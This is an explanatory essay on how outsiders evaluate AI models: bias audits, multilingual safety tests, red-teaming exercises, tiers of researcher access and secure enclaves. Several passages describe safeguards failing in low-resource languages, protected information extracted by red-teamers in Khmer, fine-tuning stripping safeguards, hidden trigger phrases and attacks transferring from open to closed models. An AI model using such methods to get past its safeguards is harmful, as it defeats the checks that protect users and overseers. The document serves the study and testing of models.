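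Amazon and Kairos could also have read *Gender Shades*, so the comparison suggests that being named puts more pressure on a company than having the information does. But the comparison is small, and nobody had measured either company in the first round, so they may have improved from an even worse start. The three named companies also knew which faces the auditors would use, so their better scores may not reflect equal progress on other faces.

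*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics, the matched-guise technique, in which listeners judge a speaker who says the same thing in two ways. The researchers gave language models pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like, without ever mentioning race. A linguist knows, for instance, that "he be working" follows a rule and means that he usually works, but someone without that knowledge might take it for a mistake and never think of testing it.

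When the researchers asked directly about Black people, GPT-4 produced mostly flattering adjectives. When they gave it text in African American English, it produced words such as "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models tested, writers of dialect texts were also assigned less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

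No court worked this way, and the models are now old, so the figures are evidence of intrinsic bias, not of harm to actual defendants. They are still good evidence about testing. Training on human preferences had improved the models' explicit statements about Black people but left the hidden prejudice in place, so a developer who tested only with explicit questions about race would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

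### Testing in many languages

The most evidence is available on language, because researchers can ask a model the same questions in several languages and compare the answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a widely used model's safeguards failed for under 1% of unsafe requests in English, but for 79% in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

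Newer tests find smaller gaps between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but gave 35 to the 375 prompts in other languages, or 9.3%, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.0013). However, 75 prompts are too few to rule out a true English rate as high as about 4%. The researchers also relied on machine translation and used another small model to label the answers.

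*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise, in which government AI institutes jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human annotators then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's.

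Results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of those in English. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. Safeguards therefore don't seem to weaken steadily as a language becomes rarer. Some unacceptable answers were gibberish or off topic, so part of the gap may come from a model's poor command of the language rather than weaker safeguards.

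The annotators were most useful where the automated method went wrong. A third model also judged the answers, and it disagreed with the human readers on 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the automated judge accepted it because of the warning. Human readers also caught errors in the test itself. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but the Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

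Safeguards can fail by being too strict as well as too weak. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people, found that some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts while others let unsafe answers through. It reports that safety judgments agreed across languages for just 12.8% of prompts. Models may be more consistent than this figure suggests. If a prompt counts as agreeing only when all 12 languages give the same result, a model that answered safely 84% of the time in each language, independently, would reach agreement on only about 12% of prompts.

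One explanation for such gaps is that safety training in English does not fully carry over to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal activity that accompanies a refusal in several models. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of the signal that they produced in English. The models seemed to recognize the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. This could help explain the failures in the other tests, although a weak internal signal does not by itself show that a model gave a harmful answer.

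All these tests start from an existing list of harms, and most use prompts translated from English. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a more open-ended exercise by Singapore's government, in which 54 specialists from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias. They worked in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and few were AI experts. Another 308 people took part online a month later.

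Before the test, the specialists discussed and ranked the biases that worried them most. The Indian group ranked caste first. The American benchmark the organizers had started from did not include caste. The Vietnamese group wanted to test for prejudice in favor of older people.

During the test, one participant asked the model for a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners with suitable names, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which matched local stereotypes. A reader who didn't know Singaporean names would have thought the conversation harmless.

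Participants flagged 829 answers in English, and annotators confirmed 408 of them (49.2%) as biased. In regional languages, participants flagged 1,380 answers and annotators confirmed 927 (67.2%). Both percentages leave out the answers that nobody flagged, so neither is a failure rate. The participants also wrote different prompts for each model, and probably wrote better ones in their own languages. Staff connected to IMDA judged the English answers, while an annotator from each country judged the rest. The exercise shows that people with local knowledge can find bias quickly through ordinary requests, but it doesn't measure how much worse the models are in Thai than in English.

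In a second exercise, more than 80 people from 14 countries tested whether applications would leak protected information, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the information from an application in English, but got it on the first attempt in Khmer. IMDA chose this case as an illustration, so it may be extreme. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the full report concluded that the weakness is more pronounced in regional languages generally.

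### A calculation for one language

An invented example makes it easier to see what a speaker of a neglected language contributes. Suppose that a model gives dangerous advice in answer to 1 in 50 prompts in a certain language, and that this language makes up 1 in 50,000 of the developer's tests. The failure then appears in

1/50 × 1/50,000 = 1/2,500,000

of the tests. By the rule for rare failures in the previous section, the developer needs about 7.5 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. For someone who tests only in that language, the number of prompts n must satisfy

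1 − (49/50)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives n = 149.

About 150 of the developer's 7.5 million prompts would be in the language, so both testers rely on about the same number of useful prompts. A developer that knew about the problem could run 149 prompts itself in a few minutes. Running 149 in each of 200 languages would take 29,800 prompts, which is a small test by industry standards.

But somebody would have to write realistic prompts in 200 languages and then judge the answers. If an automated judge missed half of the failures, the detected failure rate would fall to 1 in 100 and the number of prompts needed would double to 299. If it missed all of them, no number of prompts would be enough. An automated judge can miss a whole class of failures if it rates any answer that opens with a warning as safe.

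The same calculation shows when adding a speaker of another language helps more than adding another speaker of the same one. After one speaker has run 149 prompts, a second who runs 149 similar prompts in the same language raises the chance of finding this failure from 95% to 99.75%. If there is a similar failure in another language, a speaker who runs 149 prompts in that language raises the chance of finding it from almost zero to 95%. This assumes that failures differ between languages. If a flaw appears in every language, testing in a second one is unnecessary, and a skilled tester might find the flaw faster in English.

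### Expertise and token participation

One could object that skill matters more than variety. A person who speaks Khmer but knows nothing about testing may try 149 obvious prompts and miss a flaw that an experienced red teamer finds in ten. The cases above partly support this. Buolamwini and Gebru were computer scientists who borrowed a scale from dermatology, and the dialect study brought together linguists and people who knew how to probe language models. In Singapore, IMDA did not expect its cultural specialists to know how to evaluate a model, so it trained them on the platform and gave them examples of good and bad prompts.

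But these cases also show that expertise comes in many kinds, including some that computer science departments don't teach, such as knowing which names Singaporeans associate with which vices. The evidence therefore supports choosing examiners for varied knowledge more strongly than for varied demographic backgrounds. The two often go together, since someone who grew up with a dialect is likely to know it well, but none of these studies shows that nationality or ethnic background helps when testers know the language and setting equally well.

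A developer can recruit a varied group of testers itself, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o with testers who together spoke 45 languages. Such a group has a large advantage because it can find problems before the public uses the model. By contrast, Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found no record that any of them had access to a proprietary model before its release.

The number of languages that testers speak is nevertheless a weak measure of a panel. Readers can't learn from it how many prompts anyone tried in Kiswahili, whether a second speaker checked the answers, or whether the testers could choose which harms to look for. The Singapore specialists could influence that choice, which is how the test came to include caste. OpenAI's panel could have tested for caste prejudice only if the company had agreed that it was worth the time.

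Public bodies can run token panels too. In the joint tests, the Kenyan institute's staff wrote tasks that others ran. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of all ten member institutes and found no record that Canada had run a model in any of the three exercises either, so national income can't fully explain which institutes ran models. The documents don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role.

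The division of work may have affected the results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in the third exercise, Singapore ran the main tests and supplied the annotation guides, while France and Korea ran their own variations. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring tools. This left the people best placed to notice the errors with the least power to correct them, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that it caused the errors.

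They recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have clear rights to publish. Any panel can fairly be judged by these conditions, whoever recruits it. When the government institutes published their multilingual results, they called the models "Model A" and "Model B", so readers could not tell which developer had more to fix. If the follow-up to *Gender Shades* is a guide, this anonymity reduced the pressure on developers to improve.

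### Time, money and computing power

A varied examination often requires fluent readers' time more than anything else. The full set of prompts in the ten-language test had 699 per language, so two models gave 1,398 answers in each language. If a reader spends two minutes on each answer, one language takes about 47 hours, more than a working week, before anyone checks the reader's judgment. Most languages in that test had few reviewers and little cross-checking. IMDA also called annotation the hardest part of its first challenge. It struggled to find people who knew both the language and the culture well enough, and annotators had trouble finishing in the time allowed.

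Someone has to pay for the hours that people spend examining a model. SAfriSenti, a South African project on sentiment in local languages, ran on its university's hardware and inexpensive cloud services with no outside funding, but it relied on volunteers to label text, which limited its size. Volunteer work also favors people who can afford to work unpaid. A nurse with two jobs may know more than a graduate student about how a medical chatbot fails, but be much less able to give up a week to test it.

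Computing costs vary widely. The 2026 test of Llama in six languages ran on a single consumer computer in about two hours. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, needed about 20 hours on an advanced chip for a study of speech recognition, and paid for it with a foundation grant. A modest grant can cover computing at that scale. Larger evaluations are harder to sustain. IrokoBench, which tests models in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing, each with its own application. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

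Testing through an API can also cost more in the languages where it is most needed, because developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word in English but only part of a word in a low-resource language. Researchers also often have to pay in dollars while their own currency loses value.

Free credits from a developer give researchers immediate access to a model but leave them dependent on the company they are examining. One African benchmark, Uhura, used credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models, and it is unclear whether the researchers could renew them. A team that hopes for more credits has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the developer makes no threats. Credits also run out, while models keep changing. All 12 African projects depended on resources with an end date, and none of the benchmarking projects documented enough computing access to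 repeat its work when new models appeared. A team that finds a failure in Hausa might be unable to check six months later whether the developer has fixed it.

Even a well-funded arrangement leaves some people out. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers but no standard written form, so the Canadian team had to choose one regional variety and one script. The team's results may not hold for speakers elsewhere. The Singapore organizers acknowledged that a handful of specialists could not represent all the cultures and languages of a country such as India.

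In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, the most complete gap is in outside reports on the people who label training data and moderate harmful content. These workers know their pay, their hours and what they have to read, and can describe them without access to the model's weights. One interviewee from a nonprofit developer asked for ways for people without technical training to turn such experiences into evidence.

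## Matching the depth of access to the question

Suppose a nurse notices a chatbot giving worse medical advice to patients who write in a local dialect. The nurse tells a researcher, who wants to know whether this happens, how often, why, since when and to how many people. Anyone with an account can start to check whether it happens, but nobody outside the company can count the patients affected without its records. The chatbot and all the figures below are invented.

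### Outputs only

With black-box access, the researcher writes 400 pairs of messages about symptoms that need urgent care. Each pair describes the same symptoms, once in the dialect and once in the standard language. Doctors then grade the model's answers without knowing which version each one responds to. Suppose the model fails to recommend urgent care in 20 answers to the standard messages and 52 answers to the dialect messages, or 5% and 13%. The gap is 8 percentage points, and with 400 pairs the true gap probably lies between about 4 and 12. The researcher now knows that the problem exists and roughly how often it occurs with messages like these.

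*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them query a model and see its outputs. Those outputs are evidence about the actual system, and auditors can easily repeat the same test on models of any design.

The cause remains unknown, since the model may give worse advice or a filter may mistake a dialect word for drug slang and trigger a cautious stock reply. Asking the model to explain itself won't identify the cause, because the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). A company that learns the 400 questions could also train the model to answer those well without fixing the wider problem.

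Black-box access exposes relatively little. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the security risks of different kinds of access for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, with support from Google. Their ratings, which they called indicative, drew on discussions with 39 experts. They rated queries among the least risky kinds of access overall, but they rated the risk that someone would learn to bypass the safeguards as high and the risk that someone would train an imitation on the model's answers as medium.

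### Output probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

It then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Someone who sees only outputs sees only the picks.

Suppose the researcher asks the model to reply with A for "go to hospital" or B for "wait", and that the probability of A is 0.90 for one standard message and 0.85 for its dialect version. From outputs alone, the researcher would need about 350 replies to each message before the difference was twice its standard error. If the researcher can see the probabilities, one query for each message is enough. This access therefore lets the researcher measure far more precisely how often the problem occurs, and find small shifts that rarely change the reply.

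The saving is smaller for real advice, which can run to hundreds of tokens and word the same recommendation in many ways. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of A also depends on that reasoning, which varies between replies, so the researcher must still collect many of them. Even precise measurements on 400 messages about urgent symptoms don't show how the model gives advice on diet.

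Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. The model computes its logits by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a fixed matrix with one row for each token. The vocabulary is normally much larger than h, and at most h complete lists of logits can be linearly independent, however many someone collects. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals h, a basic measure of the model's size. An API that returns only the few highest probabilities makes this harder.

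### Fine-tuning

If a hospital plans to fine-tune the model on patient records written almost entirely in the standard language, the researcher can fine-tune it on similar records and rerun the 400 pairs. If the gap grew from 8 points to 15, the hospital would have a warning that it could not get from testing the original model.

Fine-tuning can also help show whether the model lacks medical knowledge or fails to apply it to messages in the dialect. If training on 50 dialect messages about headaches also improves the advice about chest pain, the model probably had the knowledge already. Casper and colleagues similarly recommend fine-tuning to search for harmful abilities that a model has but does not normally display.

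The researcher still can't see what changed inside the model, and may not know exactly how the developer's fine-tuning service works. The developer also takes a larger risk, because the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that fine-tuning on a few examples can remove a model's safeguards. But a service that screens the training data would block some of the tests researchers most need to run. Charnock and colleagues add that the datasets and methods researchers use to defeat safeguards could help attackers if they leaked.

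### Earlier versions and versions without safeguards

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at various stages of training. The researcher can run the same 400 pairs on each checkpoint to find out when the gap appeared. Suppose the gap is 2 points after pre-training, 3 points after fine-tuning on example conversations and 8 points after training on human raters' preferences. The raters' preferences are then the most likely cause. If switching off the product's filters reduces the gap only from 8 points to 7, the filters explain little of it.

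A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue a text instead of answering it, so the researcher would have to rewrite the messages. Its advice may also be so poor in both dialects that the gap between them means little. Nor can the researcher tell from the checkpoints which ratings caused the harm.

Without information about model versions, researchers can explain a result wrongly. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a writer who tried to explain a model's odd behavior by its training on human preferences. After publication, the writer learned from several sources that the model had never been trained that way, which made the explanations irrelevant.

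A developer can offer all these versions through an API without releasing the weights. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) makes this point about models that have only been pre-trained, and notes that developers often withdraw older models that researchers still want to study. If the nurse's chatbot has changed four times since the complaint and the company has deleted the old versions, nobody can find out when the advice got worse. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) therefore recommends clear labels and stable versions. Providing these takes computing power and staff time but reveals few secrets. A version without safeguards is more dangerous, because a dishonest tester could use it to plan a cyberattack.

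### Weights and internal activity

White-box access helps most when researchers want to know why a model behaves as it does. When a model processes a message, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact about the message from these activations.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a probe could not detect from the model's activations whether a user had professed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to either side than any number of sample answers. The evidence would be incomplete, since another probe might succeed. A probe is less useful in the dialect case, because a model has to register the dialect to understand it.

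The researcher would learn more by replacing some of the model's activations, as it reads a dialect message, with those from the matching standard message. If this restores the correct advice at one layer of the model but not at others, the advice probably goes wrong at that layer. White-box access also supplies gradients, which show how small changes in the model's internal numbers would affect its answer. The researcher can use them to search for wordings that widen the gap between the advice given for the two versions, which is much faster than guessing.

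Most evidence that these methods work comes from models with published weights. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues report in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that many evaluators do receive weights for high-stakes tests, but that most are people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

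Weights are also the most valuable thing a developer can lose. Hurel and colleagues rated the risk of theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals, and considered the ability to change them the riskiest form of access. Sharing only activations does not remove the danger. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with enough activations can approximately work out the weights.

### Training data, usage records and internal documents

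Researchers need information from outside the model to answer some questions. Casper and colleagues call access to data, code, documents and the results of a developer's own tests "outside-the-box access". The researcher could learn from the training data that the dialect appears often in jokes and hardly ever in medical texts. Records of the rating process might show that none of the raters spoke it. Internal test reports could show whether the company already knew about the gap, which no experiment on the model can establish.

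The researcher needs usage records to find out how many people the problem affects. If the chatbot receives 50,000 dialect messages a month about symptoms that need urgent care, a gap of 8 percentage points means about 4,000 additional failures a month.

Counting the messages accurately is hard. Suppose 1% of them are in the dialect, and the researcher's software recognizes 95% of those but also mislabels 2% of the others as dialect. Out of 10,000 messages, it would pick out 95 that are in the dialect and 198 that aren't. The gap between the messages it labels as dialect and the rest would then be only about 2.6 points, a third of the real gap, and a company could honestly report that the problem was small. Someone who speaks the dialect would have to check a sample.

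Usage records contain private conversations about illness, and training data reveal how a company builds its models. Hurel and colleagues rated access to training data high-risk for accidental exposure and for helping a rival reproduce a model's abilities. Bucknall and Trager add that sharing information about training data may face considerable legal barriers.

### How much access researchers need

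Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied only models that their own organization had built. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used only openly available models, five used only an API, and one used only models built by its authors' own organization. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied on an API alone, but none of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, did.

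Seven interviewees, all at universities, said access largely determined which projects they could pursue. Open models were not always a substitute. One researcher wanted to study how models keep track of letters that stand for words. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time did it poorly. Eight interviewees complained that APIs left out basic information. For instance, if a model behaved worryingly, they couldn't tell whether it had copied the behavior from its training data or developed it some other way.

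Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that offer output probabilities, stable model versions, fine-tuning, families of related models and more information about each model. They left out access to model internals because they considered it too sensitive while the methods that need it were still immature.

The sample of papers started with publications from five AI organizations and added work that cited those publications, so it reflects the needs of AI safety researchers. A nurse or a linguist might prioritize usage records. The interviews are also more than three years old.

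The study found that outputs were enough for many evaluations, while Casper and colleagues call them insufficient for audits. The two claims are compatible. The nurse's researcher wants to show that a failure exists, and 72 bad answers can do that. An auditor may have to support a company's claim that no such failure exists, which is much harder because a model that passes every black-box test can still fail. White-box methods can strengthen such a claim, although Casper and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet know how to analyze a large model thoroughly.

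Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models and then worked on the closed ones too. This shows how powerful white-box methods are, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes benefit from them without white-box access to the closed model.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the term in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to one of the standards the Code mentions. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

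| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, including from checkpoints and versions without safeguards; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, how well safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Output probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests, more settings of the product | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
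| AL3 | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward any goal, full access to the filters | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The match is the researchers' own interpretation of the Code, based on what companies have publicly said they provide. The researchers expect the levels to change as practice changes.

Labels such as "black-box" can mislead. AL1 counts as black-box access, but someone who can switch off the filters and test five checkpoints can learn much more than a customer. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2, which includes fine-tuning, as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the model's workings. The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues treats fine-tuning as white-box access, although Casper worked on both papers. A published evaluation should therefore list what the evaluators could do.

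People also disagree about the risk. Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide AL2 and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in their riskiest category, along with direct changes to the weights. That rating seems too severe for fine-tuning a separate copy that stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can delete the copy and no customer ever uses it.

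The three levels suit their original purpose of testing models for dangerous abilities, often before release. They fit the dialect case less well. None includes usage records, so even a researcher with AL3 access could not find out how many patients got worse advice.

### Studying a model in depth without a copy

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the model without letting them copy it. Withholding only part of the information works badly. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produced its text, because its replies were often offensive. People who found substitute code online had full use of the chatbot, and the rest couldn't use it at all.

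For research, Shevlane suggested hosted analysis, in which an outsider uploads a program and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. The dialect researcher could write the program that swaps activations, test it on a mock model and receive a table showing how the advice changed in each of the 400 pairs. Researchers could not copy unlimited activations, because doing so could reveal the weights. If the developer has to approve every program, they also lose much of the casual exploration that leads to unexpected findings. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over refused requests, and they describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

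A secure room at the developer's offices gives researchers more freedom, because they can work directly with the model and take nothing away. The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. But few people can travel to a company's offices for several weeks, and those who do can't rerun a test from home if they notice a mistake.

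Both arrangements protect the developer better than the researcher. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticizes many proposals because they let the developer see the evaluator's tests. A developer that has seen the tests could train on them, even by accident, and a good score for its next model would mean little.

Secure enclaves address this problem. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from MLCommons, an industry group, and from Singapore's AI safety institute.

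1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip issues a signed fingerprint of all the software running in it.
2. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted prompts.
4. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, using only code that both sides have approved.
5. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

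Either side can hide part of its code, but the hidden part may use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

In 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called such hardware the most promising way to protect private inputs, but said nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of weights. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of biology questions. The Gemini test went well beyond that trial and added less than 5% to the computing cost. However, it ran on machines with one advanced chip each, and the largest models need many chips working together.

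Evaluators still have to trust that the chip's maker and the computer's owner will not work together against them. In this test, Google supplied both the model and the cloud computers, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers' independence. An enclave also doesn't prove by itself that the model inside is the one customers use.

The larger drawback is that the enclave releases only overall scores, so it suits testing for a known failure much better than searching for a new one. The dialect researcher could learn that the gap was 8 points, but could not read the answers and notice that the model had also started to recommend the wrong dose of a painkiller. Researchers found Whisper's invented sentences by reading transcripts one at a time.

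Similar methods can protect usage records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project with the video platform Dailymotion. Researchers wrote code using mock data, and the company reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found that the platform did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos. However, Dailymotion could have refused the researchers' question, as could every other company in the projects the paper describes.

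Even a total can reveal something about an individual if the group is small. One remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise to each published count. With a fairly strict setting, the noise might average 10 people in either direction. That hardly matters for a national count of 4,000, but it makes a count of 12 in one town useless. Speakers of a rare dialect may appear only in small counts like that.

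### Shallow access for many or deep access for few

A developer with limited time and money may have to choose between giving many people black-box access and giving a few people deeper access. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that by selecting researchers for their expertise in priority areas, a developer may miss contributions it did not foresee. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) makes a related case for structured access that includes social scientists, ethicists and other people without technical training. These people may need little more than the model's outputs, provided they can ask it enough questions.

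A rough calculation shows why numbers can matter more than depth. Suppose that the model has a serious flaw in one out of every 50 settings where people use it. A thousand outsiders each know a different setting, and each has a 30% chance of finding a flaw there from outputs alone. On average, they find

1,000 × 1/50 × 0.3 = 6 flaws

Ten evaluators with full access know five settings each and find 90% of the flaws there. On average, they find

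50 × 1/50 × 0.9 = 0.9 flaws

The advantage depends on the outsiders working in varied settings. If all thousand worked in the same 20 settings, they would have only 0.4 flaws to find on average, and testers beyond the first 20 would add almost nothing.

The right depth of access also depends on the kind of flaw. Even a thousand outsiders would almost certainly never type a secret trigger phrase, such as the nonsense words in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment. An evaluator with white-box access may have a reasonable chance of finding it without knowing any particular setting. Wide access also carries security risks, because every additional account is another opportunity to look for ways around the safeguards.

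The cases in the earlier sections favor wide access. Researchers found the text Whisper invented and the stereotypes about Singaporean prisoners by examining outputs, and they found emergent misalignment by fine-tuning. None of these discoveries required the weights of a closed model. But the record is biased because outsiders have rarely had such weights, and nobody knows what they would have found with them.

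The case for starting with wide access is stronger for unforeseen harms, because someone has to suspect a problem before anyone can look for its cause. The nurse noticed the bad advice through an ordinary account and would have no use for the model's activations, but a researcher who wants to explain the advice needs them for perhaps a few weeks. Bucknall and Trager propose a version of this arrangement that gives a large group shallow access and gives trusted researchers more sensitive access when their projects require it.

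Someone has to decide which suspected harms justify deeper access. A developer that decides alone can turn down the requests most likely to embarrass it. Shevlane acknowledges the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the company's own research, and Mozilla recommends an access program with an independent mediator.

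## Access open to many researchers: published weights, public APIs and application programs

Few researchers start by asking a developer for special access. The researcher who followed up the nurse's suspicion could begin with an ordinary account, and others download published weights or apply for free credits. Liang and colleagues suggest comparing these routes by what the developer shares, with whom, when and how.

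The "what" of release covers the direct and indirect assets described earlier. For "to whom", Liang and colleagues describe three rings: colleagues whom the developer trusts, people who answer a public call and win approval, and the general public. Each ring is more diverse but less trusted than the one inside it. On "when", they want release to widen in stages, each beginning only after people have had time to analyze the model and it has met a safety standard. On "how", they treat release as a continuing duty, like maintaining software. They say researchers should be able to report failures publicly, and the developer should tell users when it changes or withdraws a model.

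| Route | What | To whom | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The model, sometimes with data and code | Anyone with enough computing power | From publication onward, with no end date | Nobody can monitor all use or recall copies |
| Public API | Outputs, sometimes fine-tuning | Paying customers in supported countries | From launch until the developer retires the model | The developer monitors use and can change the model |
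| Application program | Usually the same API, free of charge | Applicants whose affiliation or topic fits | After a monthly or quarterly review | The developer chooses, and credits run out |

### Published weights

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse. It planned to use what it learned from each release to decide about the next.

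Meanwhile, four outside groups studied the model under agreements that took extensive negotiation. Cornell University examined how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and a center at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the model's text after fine-tuning. OpenAI watched online forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code.

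The nine months produced some useful evidence. The Cornell work suggested that each increase in size improved the model's ability to fool readers by less than the one before. People who used the smaller versions also showed that the model was useful for tasks such as correcting grammar and completing computer code.

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that forums reveal little about governments or sophisticated criminals. OpenAI could not tell whether the delay had prevented misuse or whether GPT-2 was of little use to attackers. OpenAI also did not fully control the delay, because students at Brown University built and published a similar model. Most of the research concerned dangers that OpenAI had already named, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding unforeseen ones. Small versions of a model are also an unreliable guide to large ones, as GPT-3 later showed when its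 ability at addition improved suddenly with size. OpenAI staff wrote most of the account, with people from two of the partner institutions.

In May 2022, Meta published the smaller versions of OPT and offered the largest, with 175 billion weights, to researchers who applied. That July, the BigScience project published BLOOM, a model of similar size that covers 46 human languages, under a license that prohibits certain harmful uses.

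In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use LLaMA to show that a developer can hardly enforce limits on who may hold a model's weights. The formula for rare failures explains why. If 1,000 approved researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak is

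1 − (999/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

A single leak of the weights permanently moves the model from the middle ring to the outer ring. An API does not have this weakness, because a dishonest customer can share a password but not the weights.

Publishing weights doesn't give everyone practical access. BLOOM's 176 billion weights take up about 352 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than four times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. A nurse who wants to test such a model needs either the hardware of a well-equipped university or a company that hosts the model.

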